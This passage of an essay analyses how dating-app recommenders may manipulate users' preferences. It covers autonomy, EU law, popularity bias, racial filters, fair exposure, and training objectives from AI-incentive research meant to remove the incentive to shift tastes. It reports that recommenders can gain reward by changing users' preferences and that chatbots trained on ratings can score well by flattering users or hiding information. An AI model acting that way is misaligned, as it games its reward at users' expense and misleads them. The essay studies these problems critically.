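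This better describes what platforms could do than what dating apps have been shown to do, since the evidence that the apps change people's tastes is thin. Families can be at least as manipulative as platforms. In an example Klenk borrows from Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The autonomy standard would rightly rule out his conduct as well.

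Wall argues that interference by other people and natural obstruction differ less in their effect on the value of our options than philosophers commonly maintain. If so, a village with no musicians limits Ida's options about as much as an app that hides them. The main difference is responsibility, since a company chose the app's ranking and could change it next week, while nobody decided that the village should have no musicians.

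### No neutral ranking

An operator might reply that it has to put somebody first. Sorting by newest favours people who have just joined, and sorting by distance reproduces any segregation between neighbourhoods. Random order treats candidates equally, but it buries the few people a user would like among thousands of others. It can also affect the user's preferences, which drifted in a simulation by Carroll and colleagues even when the recommender picked content at random.

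Some defenders of nudges argue that because every way of presenting a choice influences people, deliberately picking one isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives a counterexample in which Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so packed that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did.

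The story shows that an operator can't defend a self-serving ranking by pointing out that every ranking has effects, but it doesn't show which ranking to use. Jones could have stopped pushing, whereas an operator has to choose some order, so the standard can't reasonably require neutrality. It can still require that the order serve a purpose the user shares and can change. Showing the nearest people first reflects a user's own reasons if they ask for it because they don't drive, but not if the operator imposes it to keep people swiping.

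### When knowing doesn't help

Susser and colleagues accept that merely notifying people of hidden influence is not enough to neutralise manipulation. People would need to know who was manipulating them, with what strategy and why.

Even full disclosure should work better for some practices than for others. Once Nora learns that a 90% match is really a 30% match, she has no reason to keep believing the higher figure. But if she likes a face because the platform has shown it to her repeatedly, she has no false belief to give up. In one experiment on repeated exposure, ratings rose only when participants consciously saw the faces, so noticing the repetition doesn't seem to prevent the effect. The experiment didn't test disclosure, though, which would also require participants to know how repetition affects liking.

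Klenk also worries that if manipulation stops being manipulation once the target spots it, the easiest policy is to educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators, and victims who fail to spot it may seem partly to blame. The autonomy standard can avoid both problems. If Ida notices what her app is doing, dislikes it and finds her tastes changing anyway, the new taste fails Christman's test because she resisted the change. When an influence works even on people who know about it, the operator has to reduce the influence.

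### Welcome discoveries

A strict version of the standard could forbid changes that people are right to welcome. Suppose a man grew up distrusting people of another faith. When he joined a dating app, he would have objected to being shown them. The app shows him a few, and he falls in love with one. If his earlier objection counts as resistance, his new preference isn't autonomous under the strict standard.

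Christman could reply that resistance based on prejudice isn't even minimally rational. This helps with crude prejudice, but many mistaken refusals, such as a city dweller's refusal to consider anyone from the countryside, are rational enough to pass a minimal test.

A more useful test is how the app changed his mind. Meeting a few people he hadn't considered gave him new experience to judge by, and his reasons for loving this woman come from knowing her. Wall thinks people have an autonomy-based interest in carrying out their plans and also in revising them after exposure to new ways of living. Showing him a few unfamiliar people among his usual matches serves the second interest and does little damage to the first. Showing him nobody else until he gave in would damage the first far more.

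It would also be different if he had set a filter and the app had secretly ignored it. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Irving's action seems justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. An operator that thinks a filter is unwise can usually do better too, by asking the user to reconsider.

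### What European law requires

Two European Union laws cover parts of this standard. The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. Article 27 requires a platform's terms and conditions to explain, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change the parameters. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers the practice.

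Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet three conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, which is closer to Klenk's view than to Susser and colleagues'. However, the damage to decision-making that Susser and colleagues consider fundamental isn't enough by itself for the ban to apply.

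A false match score is deceptive, but the AI Act would probably not cover it in most cases, because a wasted evening is not significant harm. A fixed formula for calculating match percentages, like OkCupid's, may not even count as an AI system. The law on unfair commercial practices fits better, especially if the false score leads someone to pay for a subscription.

Both laws leave an app mostly free to show a user the same face repeatedly. The face is visible, so the practice isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, and significant harm would again be difficult to show. Article 27 would require the operator to disclose the repetition only if it were one of the recommender's main parameters. Both laws also let an app truthfully tell users who likes them and charge for that information. Article 25 might apply if an operator timed these notices to keep people from leaving.

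Article 27 fits the narrowed menu best. An app that ranked people by their chance of replying would have to disclose this in its terms. Only very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Omar could learn from the terms that his chance of a reply affects whom he sees, but not how many As had seen his profile or that some of them would have liked him.

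## The interests of the people who are recommended

Under all three standards, an app is responsible to the person looking at profiles. But every profile belongs to another user, who has an interest in who sees it. A film isn't harmed when a recommender leaves it out, though its maker may lose money. *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2024) points out that the suppliers of films, music and consumer goods are firms, whereas a dating recommendation has individual people on both sides.

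Giving some users exactly what they want can wrong someone else. Suppose every man on an app slightly prefers seeing other women to seeing Grace. If the app gives each man his ideal list, none of the men has a complaint, but Grace is using a service that never shows her to anyone.

The political theorist Elsa Kugelberg (2025), in *Dating Apps and the Digital Sexual Sphere*, argues that people have three claims in their romantic and sexual lives: a claim against wrongful interference, such as threats; a claim to equal standing; and a claim to better opportunities for the relationships they want, provided that this doesn't unreasonably burden others. Equal standing includes "sexual standing", which a person has if some relevant people consider them a possible partner without degrading them. An app can't make a man consider Grace, but its ranking affects whether he gets the chance to.

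### Popularity, revenue and matches

*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, by Musa Eren Çeldir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang, shows how unequal these chances can be. Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, gives a fuller account. The data cover about 243,000 users of a large South Korean platform and over 30 million interactions in 15 months. Each day the platform sent every user two cards, each with a photo and basic details of a possible partner. Users paid to open a card and to send a message, which the recipient could accept or ignore.

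Users also rated the people they saw from 1 to 5. After adjustment for sex, age and other details, each extra point on a person's average rating went with 64% more recommendations, so someone rated 4 would appear about 2.7 times as often as a similar person rated 2. This correlation doesn't prove that the platform ranked people by their ratings, because a system that predicted individual tastes well would also show widely liked people more often. But popular women accepted only 7.8% of messages, compared with 13% for less popular women, so the platform was favouring women who were less likely to accept.

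To explain why a platform would do this, the researchers built a model with three stages. The platform first chooses what share of the women it shows to men are popular. Men then decide whether to pay to send a message, and finally women decide whether to accept. A man writes when p × u − c > v, where *c* is the fee. A match with a popular woman is worth an extra *q* on average, but she has better alternatives, and α measures how much choosier this makes her. Everyone also becomes choosier as the number of messages grows.

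If we ignore this crowding and assume a negligible fee, a popular woman accepts a message with probability (1 − αq)/2. A man who sees her sends her a message with a probability equal to that one multiplied by (½ + q). The value of *q* is 0 for less popular women, and the table uses 0.5 for popular women.

| Woman shown | Chance he writes | Chance she accepts | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
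| Less popular | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Popular, slightly choosier (α = 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| Popular, much choosier (α = 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |

A platform that earns money from messages would show the popular woman whether she is slightly or much choosier. This also produces the most matches if she is only slightly choosier, but not if she is much choosier. Her choosiness reduces both revenue and matches because men expect rejection and write less. It reduces matches further because she rejects many of the men who do write.

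If popular women are so choosy that α exceeds 2/(2q + 1), men become discouraged, and even a revenue-maximising platform earns more by showing them less popular women. Crowding moves the most profitable mix of popular and less popular women towards an even split.

The researchers then simulated the platform, using a machine-learning model of how its real users behaved. The table shows the results of recommending women to men.

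| Platform's aim | Share of recommended women who were popular | Messages from men | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 |
| Matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 |
| None (random choice) | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 |

Optimizing for matches instead of revenue produced 38% more matches from 19% fewer messages. The two aims barely conflicted when the platform recommended men to women. Popular men made up 68% of recommendations under one aim and 66% under the other, and the number of matches differed by no more than 2%. Çeldir attributes this to selectivity, since popular women were 70% more selective than less popular women, while popular men were only 19% more selective than other men.

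Çeldir concludes that some bias against unpopular users can increase both revenue and matches. The comparison with random choice doesn't establish this, because random choice also makes no use of what the platform knows about who would like whom. The match-maximising system recommended only slightly more popular women to men than random choice did, yet it produced three times as many matches. Most of that gain probably came from better predictions. A fairer test would use the same predictions but require equal exposure.

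In an extension of the model, good matches attract new users, and a platform with a lot of room to grow recommends almost as if it were maximising matches. A mature platform has less reason to do so. It can also sell exposure directly. Tinder's Boost puts a user at the top of nearby people's lists for half an hour, which moves others down. Kugelberg quotes a 23-year-old man who says he now gets likes and matches almost only when he pays.

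According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers want platforms to be more open about how their algorithms work. That would help Grace understand why so few people see her, but it wouldn't get her profile onto anyone's list.

### From exposure to desirability

Differences in popularity can reinforce themselves in a platform's data without changing anyone's taste. Kugelberg describes how, when many users reject people with certain characteristics, a system learns to treat similar profiles as less attractive, and those profiles then get fewer matches. The system may also attribute this preference to users who don't have it, because they resemble users who do.

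*Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) reports that in 2016 a BuzzFeed reporter found that Coffee Meets Bagel showed users only people of their own race, even when they had said they had no preference. Those users had no chance to correct the app by choosing someone of another race.

It is less clear whether such a loop also changes whom people find desirable. Some studies suggest that repeated exposure or a visible popularity rating can make someone more appealing, but none of the live experiments shows that ranking popular people higher makes users' tastes converge on them. Çeldir's model keeps tastes fixed, and other simulations assume the effect without testing it.

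Lefkowitz mentions research in which men who used dating platforms heavily had less favourable views of multiculturalism and found sexual racism more acceptable. This is a correlation, and it may arise because men with such views use the platforms more.

*Not Just a Preference*, by Ma and Gajos, gives more direct evidence from an online experiment. On a simulated dating site, swiping and match scores led people to make racially biased choices even when they said they hadn't considered race. Design can therefore affect how much race counts in a choice, but the experiment doesn't show a lasting change in taste.

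### The case for designing against racial bias

In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argue that platforms should use their design to reduce bias in intimate choices. Culture shapes people's preferences, and apps influence how people act on them. Private choices also have wider effects, since marriage within racial groups helps to maintain segregation and income inequality. Every design affects whom users meet, so Hutson (2019) says in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* that platforms "cannot remain neutral".

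The proposals are fairly modest. An app could drop race from its search tools and let people describe themselves in other ways. The Japanese gay app 9Monsters, for instance, sorts users into nine types of fictional monster. An app could also post messages that encourage inclusion, or ban users from stating racial preferences in their profiles, as the gay dating app Hornet does. Hutson and colleagues think such changes can alter troubling patterns "without overriding users' decisional autonomy".

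Lefkowitz reports that Black people are ten times more likely to message white people than the reverse, but this may reflect the number of users in each group rather than their preferences. If a site had ten white users for every Black user, random messaging would produce the same ratio. *Sexual Racism* (Bedi, 2015) cites better evidence for these patterns from OkCupid. Match scores, which ignored appearance, were about equal across racial groups, but reply rates differed a lot, with Black women and Asian men the least likely to get messages or replies.

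Bedi, a political theorist, argues that this is unjust because nearly everyone needs the chance of a mutual romantic relationship, whatever else they want from life. In this respect it is like the opportunity to get a job, which most theories of justice already cover. Bedi objects only to racial preferences that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes. The objection doesn't extend to a preference for tall people, which may disappoint short people, because height doesn't have the same social and historical importance.

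### Three objections

Grace may have a claim against the app to a fair chance of being shown to men who might be interested in her, even though critics can reply that nobody is owed attraction. Kugelberg agrees that people have no duty to consider anyone as a partner and that there can be no right to sex, so Grace's claim would not extend to any man's interest.

Another objection is that steering people's desires is paternalistic. According to a study described in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia*, these choices are personal, but platforms are reluctant to intervene because they mistakenly believe that desires exist independently of design and culture. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because culture also shapes religious commitments, and that doesn't entitle a dating company to change them.

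Whether removing a race filter is paternalistic depends on the reason. It is paternalistic if the aim is to help users discover people they didn't know they would like, because it overrides their choices for their own good. Removing the filter for Grace's sake isn't paternalistic, although it requires other people to give up some control for her benefit.

Removing a racial filter shows people more profiles without trying to change their preferences. As Bedi notes in later work that Kugelberg cites, people can still act on a racial preference after the filter has gone. They can pass on any profile they see. Showing people profiles of a particular race in order to make them prefer that race would be much harder to defend.

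Some racial patterns also arise because users expect rejection rather than because of their tastes. An operator can weaken these patterns without steering anyone's desires by showing users who has liked them, as in the experiment by Yoo and colleagues.

The third objection is that minority users may need filters to find one another. Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Bias and Diversity I* (2017) records a similar question about housing, where a Muslim in a neighbourhood unfriendly to Muslims might want a Muslim roommate. Someone who wants a partner with the same experience of racism may also need a filter.

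Filters are also much more useful to small groups. Suppose an app shows six profiles a day at random. Someone whose group makes up 5% of users would see another member about once every three days without a filter and six every day with one. For someone whose group makes up 80%, a filter raises the daily number only from 4.8 to 6. A ban on race filters would therefore hurt the smaller group far more.

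### Simulating the interventions

Ionescu and colleagues tested several of these proposals on their simulated dating platform. Removing the race filter raised the interracial share of long-term relationships but reduced the total number of relationships by almost 20%. For every 100 relationships that formed with the filter, about 10 of them interracial, roughly 80 formed without it, about 15 of them interracial. Around half of the rise in the interracial share therefore came from the loss of same-race couples.

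The relationships disappeared because many simulated users wanted a partner of their own race, had more trouble finding one, and left after too many failed searches. A milder change kept the filter but also showed people who hadn't stated their race. This raised the interracial share by 3.4 percentage points and had much less effect on users' satisfaction.

Another intervention set a norm on the platform that race shouldn't matter. It is the only one of the three that works mainly by changing users' preferences, which it does gradually. On its own, it raised the interracial share by about 4 points. But once users began dating offline, the norms of the wider society pulled their preferences back, and this fluctuation made it harder for them to settle on a partner.

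All these results depend on the model's assumptions. Its users are all heterosexual, and each filters only by the trait they care about most. Removing the race filter has less effect when other traits reveal a person's race. The model also leaves out matching algorithms, so the results apply better to sites where people search than to apps that choose a few profiles for them.

### Sharing out exposure

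Tomita and Yokoyama propose a way for a recommender to divide exposure among users. They define a person's opportunity as the person's positions in other people's recommendation lists, with more weight on positions near the top. One user envies another on the same side of the market if they would expect more matches with the other's positions than with their own. They call a recommendation policy fair if no user envies another.

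To get close to this, their method maximises the product of everyone's expected matches instead of the sum. The product is zero if anyone's expected matches are zero, so the method can't hide anyone completely. In experiments with synthetic and real data, it almost eliminated envy while keeping total matches competitive with existing methods.

The choice of rule matters, as we can see with Emi and Aya, the two women in the example of CoupLink's ranking formula. Suppose 100 men each have one place left on their lists, and each has a 0.032 chance of matching with Emi if he sees her and a 0.005 chance of matching with Aya if he sees her.

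| Rule | Places for Emi | Places for Aya | Emi's expected matches | Aya's expected matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Largest product | 50 | 50 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| Equal matches | 13.5 | 86.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

With 50 places each, Aya would gain nothing by swapping places with Emi, so she doesn't envy her, although Emi still gets far more matches. Fairness in this sense concerns the chance to appear and doesn't guarantee equal results. It reduces the total by 42% here, but this is an extreme case because every man has the same chances with the two women. When men's tastes differ, an app can often give both women good places by showing each to the men most likely to match with her. CoupLink's cap on expected matches, which is meant to prevent crowding, would also free places for Aya.

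These methods take the predicted preferences as given. Aya's chance of a match is low mainly because she returns few likes, so she has little reason to complain. If it were low because men passed over women of her race, the numbers in the table would be the same, but she would have much more reason to complain. An operator therefore has to know why someone gets few matches before it can tell whether equal exposure is enough.

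### When two users' claims conflict

Suppose Grace is Black, and a user called Daniel asks his dating app not to show him Black women. Most men nearby have done the same, so hardly anyone sees Grace's profile.

Revealed preference gives the app evidence about both Daniel and Grace. His filter shows whom he wants to see, and her daily visits show that she wants people to see her. But this evidence doesn't establish how to weigh his convenience against her chances. The operator could add up everyone's likes or matches, but that assumes a larger total justifies leaving someone with nothing, as happens to Aya in the table's first row.

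Requiring reflective endorsement sometimes removes the conflict. If Daniel thought about where his preference came from, he might be ashamed of it and want the filter gone. If he still approved of it, the conflict would remain, because each user would endorse their own preference. Popularity bias is even less likely to disappear on reflection, because few people would feel they had to reject a preference for good-looking partners.

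Both users can appeal to autonomy. The filter lets Daniel search according to his own reasons, while Grace needs an adequate range of options, which she can't have if nobody can find her. Autonomy doesn't determine how much control Daniel should give up to widen Grace's options. Kugelberg's three claims leave a similar gap, because somebody has to judge when improving one person's choices places an unreasonable burden on another.

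The operator therefore needs a further principle of fairness. It could guarantee everyone a minimum amount of exposure, maximise the product of expected matches, or follow Bedi and refuse to reinforce racial hierarchy. These principles can favour different people. A guaranteed minimum would help an unpopular white man as much as Grace, while Bedi's principle wouldn't help him at all.

If the app followed a principle that compares what each person loses, it would probably remove Daniel's filter. If a tenth of the women on the app are Black, he would have to skip about one extra profile in ten, while Grace could gain most of her potential audience. The same principle could let Grace filter for Black men. If Black users are a small minority and all of them filtered this way, everyone else would lose only a small part of their audience. But to apply different rules to Daniel and Grace, the app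 would have to record their race and decide which groups may filter, and some users would reasonably object to both.

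## Training objectives and design rules that limit influence on preferences

Whichever standard an operator adopts, its software needs a score to maximise. One such score, real-time reward, values each suggestion by the user's preferences at that moment. Under it, an app scored highest by leading Omar to prefer people who were likely to say yes to him. Researchers have proposed several other scores to remove or weaken this incentive, and these differ mainly in whose preferences count.

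### Initial or final preferences

An operator could score every suggestion by the preferences the user had on joining. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this objective initial reward. Ten As are worth 10 and ten Bs are worth 5 by the tastes Omar had when he joined, so the app shows him As and gains nothing by changing his tastes.

Serving a user's revealed or stated preferences as they stood on one date requires a record of what the user wanted before the app had any influence. Dating apps have only poor substitutes for that record. Sign-up questionnaires predict attraction badly, and a user's first likes depend on which profiles the app shows first.

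The objective also causes lock-in. If Omar fell for a B at work and came to prefer Bs without the app's influence, the app would keep showing him As.

Initial reward can even lead people to abandon the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because it considers only his original preferences. Similarly, a man might join a dating app wanting to date as many people as possible, grow sick of doing so, and still get suggestions chosen for that purpose.

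The opposite approach judges everything by the preferences the user ends up with. This is closer to reflective endorsement, since people often judge better with hindsight. The operator can also collect the data by asking users afterwards.

| Values used to score the suggestions | Ten As | Ten Bs |
|---|---|---|
| Those Omar had on joining | 10 | 5 |
| Those he has after seeing three Bs | 2 | 30 |
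| Those that each series leaves him with | 10 | 30 |

The last row matches the formal definition of final reward. Seeing only As doesn't change Omar's preferences, so he still values As as he did at the start. Always showing Bs scores highest under either interpretation.

Final reward gives the app a stronger incentive to change Omar than real-time reward does, because the app also gets credit for the first three Bs, which he didn't much want at the time. Under final reward, changing him scores higher within three suggestions, by 9 to 3, whereas under real-time reward it took four. In the 2024 paper's example, final reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if the system acts only once.

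Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings has a similar objective. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them or hiding information. An AI matchmaker trained on users' ratings at the end of a conversation would have the same incentive.

### Natural drift as a baseline

Since people's tastes change anyway, an operator might penalise only unusual changes. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. Their two simple versions are no change at all and the drift that would occur if a recommender picked content at random.

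Their system scores each item a user chooses against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had under random suggestions. It adds the three scores with equal weight. The first score rewards revealed preference, while the other two protect autonomy by penalizing the system for shifting the user's preferences.

In the simulation described earlier, the long-horizon recommender that maximised engagement alone scored 6.33 on this sum. A recommender that maximised the sum scored 16.05, and its users' choices were worth 6.21 by their original preferences, compared with −0.08 under the engagement-only recommender. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%. The paper describes this as a slight loss, but it would be a large one for a dating company.

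An operator can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a recommender on users simulated by the neural network they had trained to estimate those preferences. That recommender scored 15.52 on the sum, almost as much as the one trained on the "real" users. This is encouraging, although the "real" users were simulated too.

A penalty for changing someone's preferences may be too small to prevent the change, as Omar's case shows. Suppose random suggestions would not change his tastes. Always showing As then scores 10 on each of the three measures, for a total of 30. Always showing Bs scores 22.5 on his current preferences and 5 on each of the other two measures, for a total of 32.5, so the app still changes his tastes. Preventing this over ten suggestions would require giving each protective term more than 1.25 times the weight of his current preferences, or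 about twice their weight over a very long series.

Random suggestions may also change people. If half the candidates on the app are Bs, a random menu will take six suggestions on average to show Omar his third B. Judged by the tastes he would probably have at each point under that menu, ten Bs are worth about 15.3 and ten As about 6.7. The baseline then favours the change it was meant to discourage, and always showing Bs scores higher overall, 42.8 to 26.7.

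### The user without the system

A better baseline might be the person the user would have been without the app. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) attributes this idea to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which makes a slightly different proposal.

Everitt and colleagues draw causal diagrams, including one in which a system's choice of posts affects a user's opinions, which affect the clicks the system is designed to maximise. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if such a chain runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score. To break the chain, they propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The app would earn its point if the model predicted that Omar would like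 the candidate, given his preferences when he joined.

The model has to predict how the user would respond if earlier posts had not influenced them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how people respond to each item offered on its own. Few dating app users could provide such data, because many arrive after years on other apps. Since the model is frozen, it also has the same lock-in problem as initial reward.

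A score that actually used the preferences Omar would have had without the app could follow changes in his preferences that would have happened anyway. If he would have fallen for a B at work, the app could start showing him Bs. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of score the natural shifts reward. But nobody can observe what Omar would have preferred without the app. An operator could survey similar people who don't use it, but they may differ from its users in other ways, and some will be using a rival app.

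This objective comes closest to the part of the autonomy standard about how a preference formed, but it doesn't reward an app for helping people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. If Leila would have kept falling for unreliable men without the app, the app scores highest by continuing to recommend them to her.

### Removing preference change from the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more flexible method. Designers first mark part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that it is hard to say what we want for it. To score a suggestion, the system forecasts its consequences but substitutes the preferences the user would have had if the system had taken some default action. The score therefore excludes any gain that comes through changed preferences.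 The system then picks the suggestion with the highest score.

The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way round and gets a reward of 1. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short path.

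An app built this way wouldn't show Omar Bs to change his tastes. If he came to prefer Bs because of someone at work, the app could adjust its next suggestion, which avoids the lock-in. The method fits the autonomy standard quite well, since it stops the system from using people's tastes as a means to a higher score and doesn't require anyone to decide which tastes are best.

Farquhar and colleagues tested it on the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. They filled in the preferences in three ways: by simulating a random recommender, by assuming that preferences drift according to a simple rule, and by freezing them at their starting point. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

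None of them stopped preferences from changing, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations change their preferences, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to change preferences makes a system safe only if those preferences are "stable", meaning that actions that aren't aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. Omar's tastes weren't stable. His one-step app had no incentive to change them, but it did so when it ran out of As for three days.

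The method is also hard to apply, because the operator needs a correct causal model and some way of observing preferences. Beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the effects the method relies on, so the operator also needs a good simulator or strong assumptions.

Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. If a dating company protected only users' tastes, its system could still gain by lowering *v*, for example by convincing users that nobody better was coming.

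### Asking which changes are welcome

Ashton and Franklin object that these methods treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help its user, but a causal diagram of the change would look the same as one of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that a system must learn people's preferences about their own preferences, including which ways of changing them are acceptable.

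They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If someone has watched several musicals from the 1970s, the system could ask whether this reflects their taste, and treat the viewing as an anomaly if they say no. A dating app could ask Nora the same question after a week in which she liked a lot of climbers.

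The proposal combines reflective endorsement with the consent that autonomy requires, but the data it needs are the hardest of all to get. Before asking Omar's permission, the app would have to know that three Bs would change him, and no dating experiment has measured an effect that precisely. The paper does not test the proposal.

Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a system could change people's second-order preferences and so obtain their permission. They don't know how easy this would be, though they expect second-order preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. That seems right for Leila, who formed hers through four bad relationships, but someone who has never thought about the matter might accept the app's suggestion.

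Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a system that would maximise an estimate of the user's well-being under three limits. The user has to endorse the outcome at the end, the system can't make the user's false beliefs worse, and preferences can move only so far from a baseline, both in total and at each step. The limit on false beliefs would rule out OkCupid's false match scores. The baseline can be a person instead of a random menu. For education, they suggest a human tutor, so a dating app could use a human matchmaker.

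But Kanwal and Tran's endorsement test relies on the user's final preferences, so an app could pass it by changing those preferences until the user approves. Little except the limit on how far preferences can move prevents this, and that limit only compares average preferences under the system and under the baseline. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, users who start out the same move in opposite directions by chance, and these changes largely cancel out in the average. An app could therefore change nearly everyone's preferences and stay well within the limit. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of each limit and report no experiments.

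### Too risky or too timid

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in 2024, including versions of most of those above. They found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is often too cautious to be useful.

Under their own most careful proposal, a system may act only if the outcome is at least as good as if it had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences the user could come to hold. Among the policies that pass this test, the system uses one that no other policy beats by every set of preferences. The result for Omar's app depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means.

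Suppose it means that Omar gets no matches. Then every mix of ten As and Bs passes, because his old and new tastes both give it a positive value. No mix is better than another by both sets of tastes, so the rule doesn't determine which one the app should show.

Now suppose doing nothing leaves him with his current app, which shows him five As and five Bs. That mix is worth 7.5 by his old tastes and 16 by his new ones. Replacing a B with an A lowers the total by his new tastes, and replacing an A with a B lowers it by his old ones, so the only mix that passes is the one he already gets.

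Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between acting only where no version of the user would object, which often means doing almost nothing, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Someone who joins a dating app wants to meet people, so an app that avoids influencing users by never suggesting anyone new also fails them.

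Some researchers build "proactive" recommenders, which deliberately change users' preferences by steering them smoothly towards chosen items while trying to keep them satisfied. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses this approach to treat items more fairly, and notes that most earlier work doesn't say clearly how to choose the target items. On a dating app, this approach would mean trying to change men's tastes for Grace's benefit, instead of only giving her a fair chance of being seen.

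### Measuring drift on a live app

An operator can find out whether its recommender changes people before solving these problems. It could start by filling one place on each day's menu at random. Random choice produced about two-thirds fewer matches than the best system in Çeldir's simulation, but randomizing only one place in six would lose far fewer matches.

To separate users' taste from their hope of a match, the operator could draw the random profiles from people who have already liked the user and tell the user so, which brings *p* close to 1. It would then watch for changes in which of these people users accept. The operator can detect such drift much sooner in a group than in one person. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of climbers whom users like takes about 350 responses before the change and 350 after. A thousand users could supply 350 responses in a day, but Nora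 alone would need about a year for each set if she saw one such climber a day.

Without a comparison group, the operator still wouldn't know whether its ranking had caused the drift. It could give a random tenth of users a ranking that doesn't learn from their likes, then show both groups the same profiles after six months and compare their choices. The video platform studied by Luo and colleagues followed a random tenth of its users for eight weeks after its campaign, so a large company can do this. However, the two groups on that platform saw different feeds. The regional trials by Rios and colleagues and by Sekiya and colleagues lasted only a week or two and counted likes, messages and matches.

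Grindr users who see popular profiles because they withheld consent can't serve as a held-out group, since they may differ from users who consented. Even a randomly chosen held-out group has limits on a dating app, because its members can still meet and be liked by users outside the group.

Operators could also ask users about changes in the app's suggestions. This is better than asking how their own ideals have changed, which Driebe and colleagues found people are bad at noticing. An app could tell Ida that it has shown her twice as many teachers since March and ask whether she wants this to continue. The app can get the figure from its records, so Ida only has to decide whether she wants the change. The browser extension by Barua and colleagues did something similar for YouTube, with 15 people.

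### Matchmakers that ask about aims

Several new services question users at length before suggesting anyone. Known's voice interviews last 30 minutes, according to Song (2026) in *AI Dating App*. A Singapore government agency is piloting FirstDate, a service for government workers that starts with a questionnaire of over 30 questions, according to Kai (2026) in *How Singapore’s government-run dating service works*.

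The Chinese app Liangpei goes further in asking what users are trying to achieve. *他做了款“AI红娘”，想让真诚的人“脱单”* (陈, 2026) describes a sign-up call of up to 20 minutes in which an AI matchmaker asks about family, education, work, interests and plans for the future. The app recently added five questions, including whether the user wants a long-term relationship and is willing to be patient. If the user answers no to any of them, the app closes.

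About 60% of people gave up during Liangpei's sign-up in the first two months. The founder, Zeng Xinxun, thinks this makes the app better for those who stay. That may be true, but those users are unusually determined, so comparing them with users of other apps can't show that Liangpei's interviews work. The article gives no figures for dates or relationships.

A user's stated aim gives the operator a fixed reference. If Leila says at the start that she wants someone reliable, the operator can check its suggestions against this months later, and a rise in her likes for charming men won't count as success. But the interview that elicits the aim can also shape it. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment on Bluesky feeds, the AI interviewer improved people's feeds and also suggested directions to them. If a matchmaker's first question is about long-term relationships, users can tell what sort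 of answer is expected.

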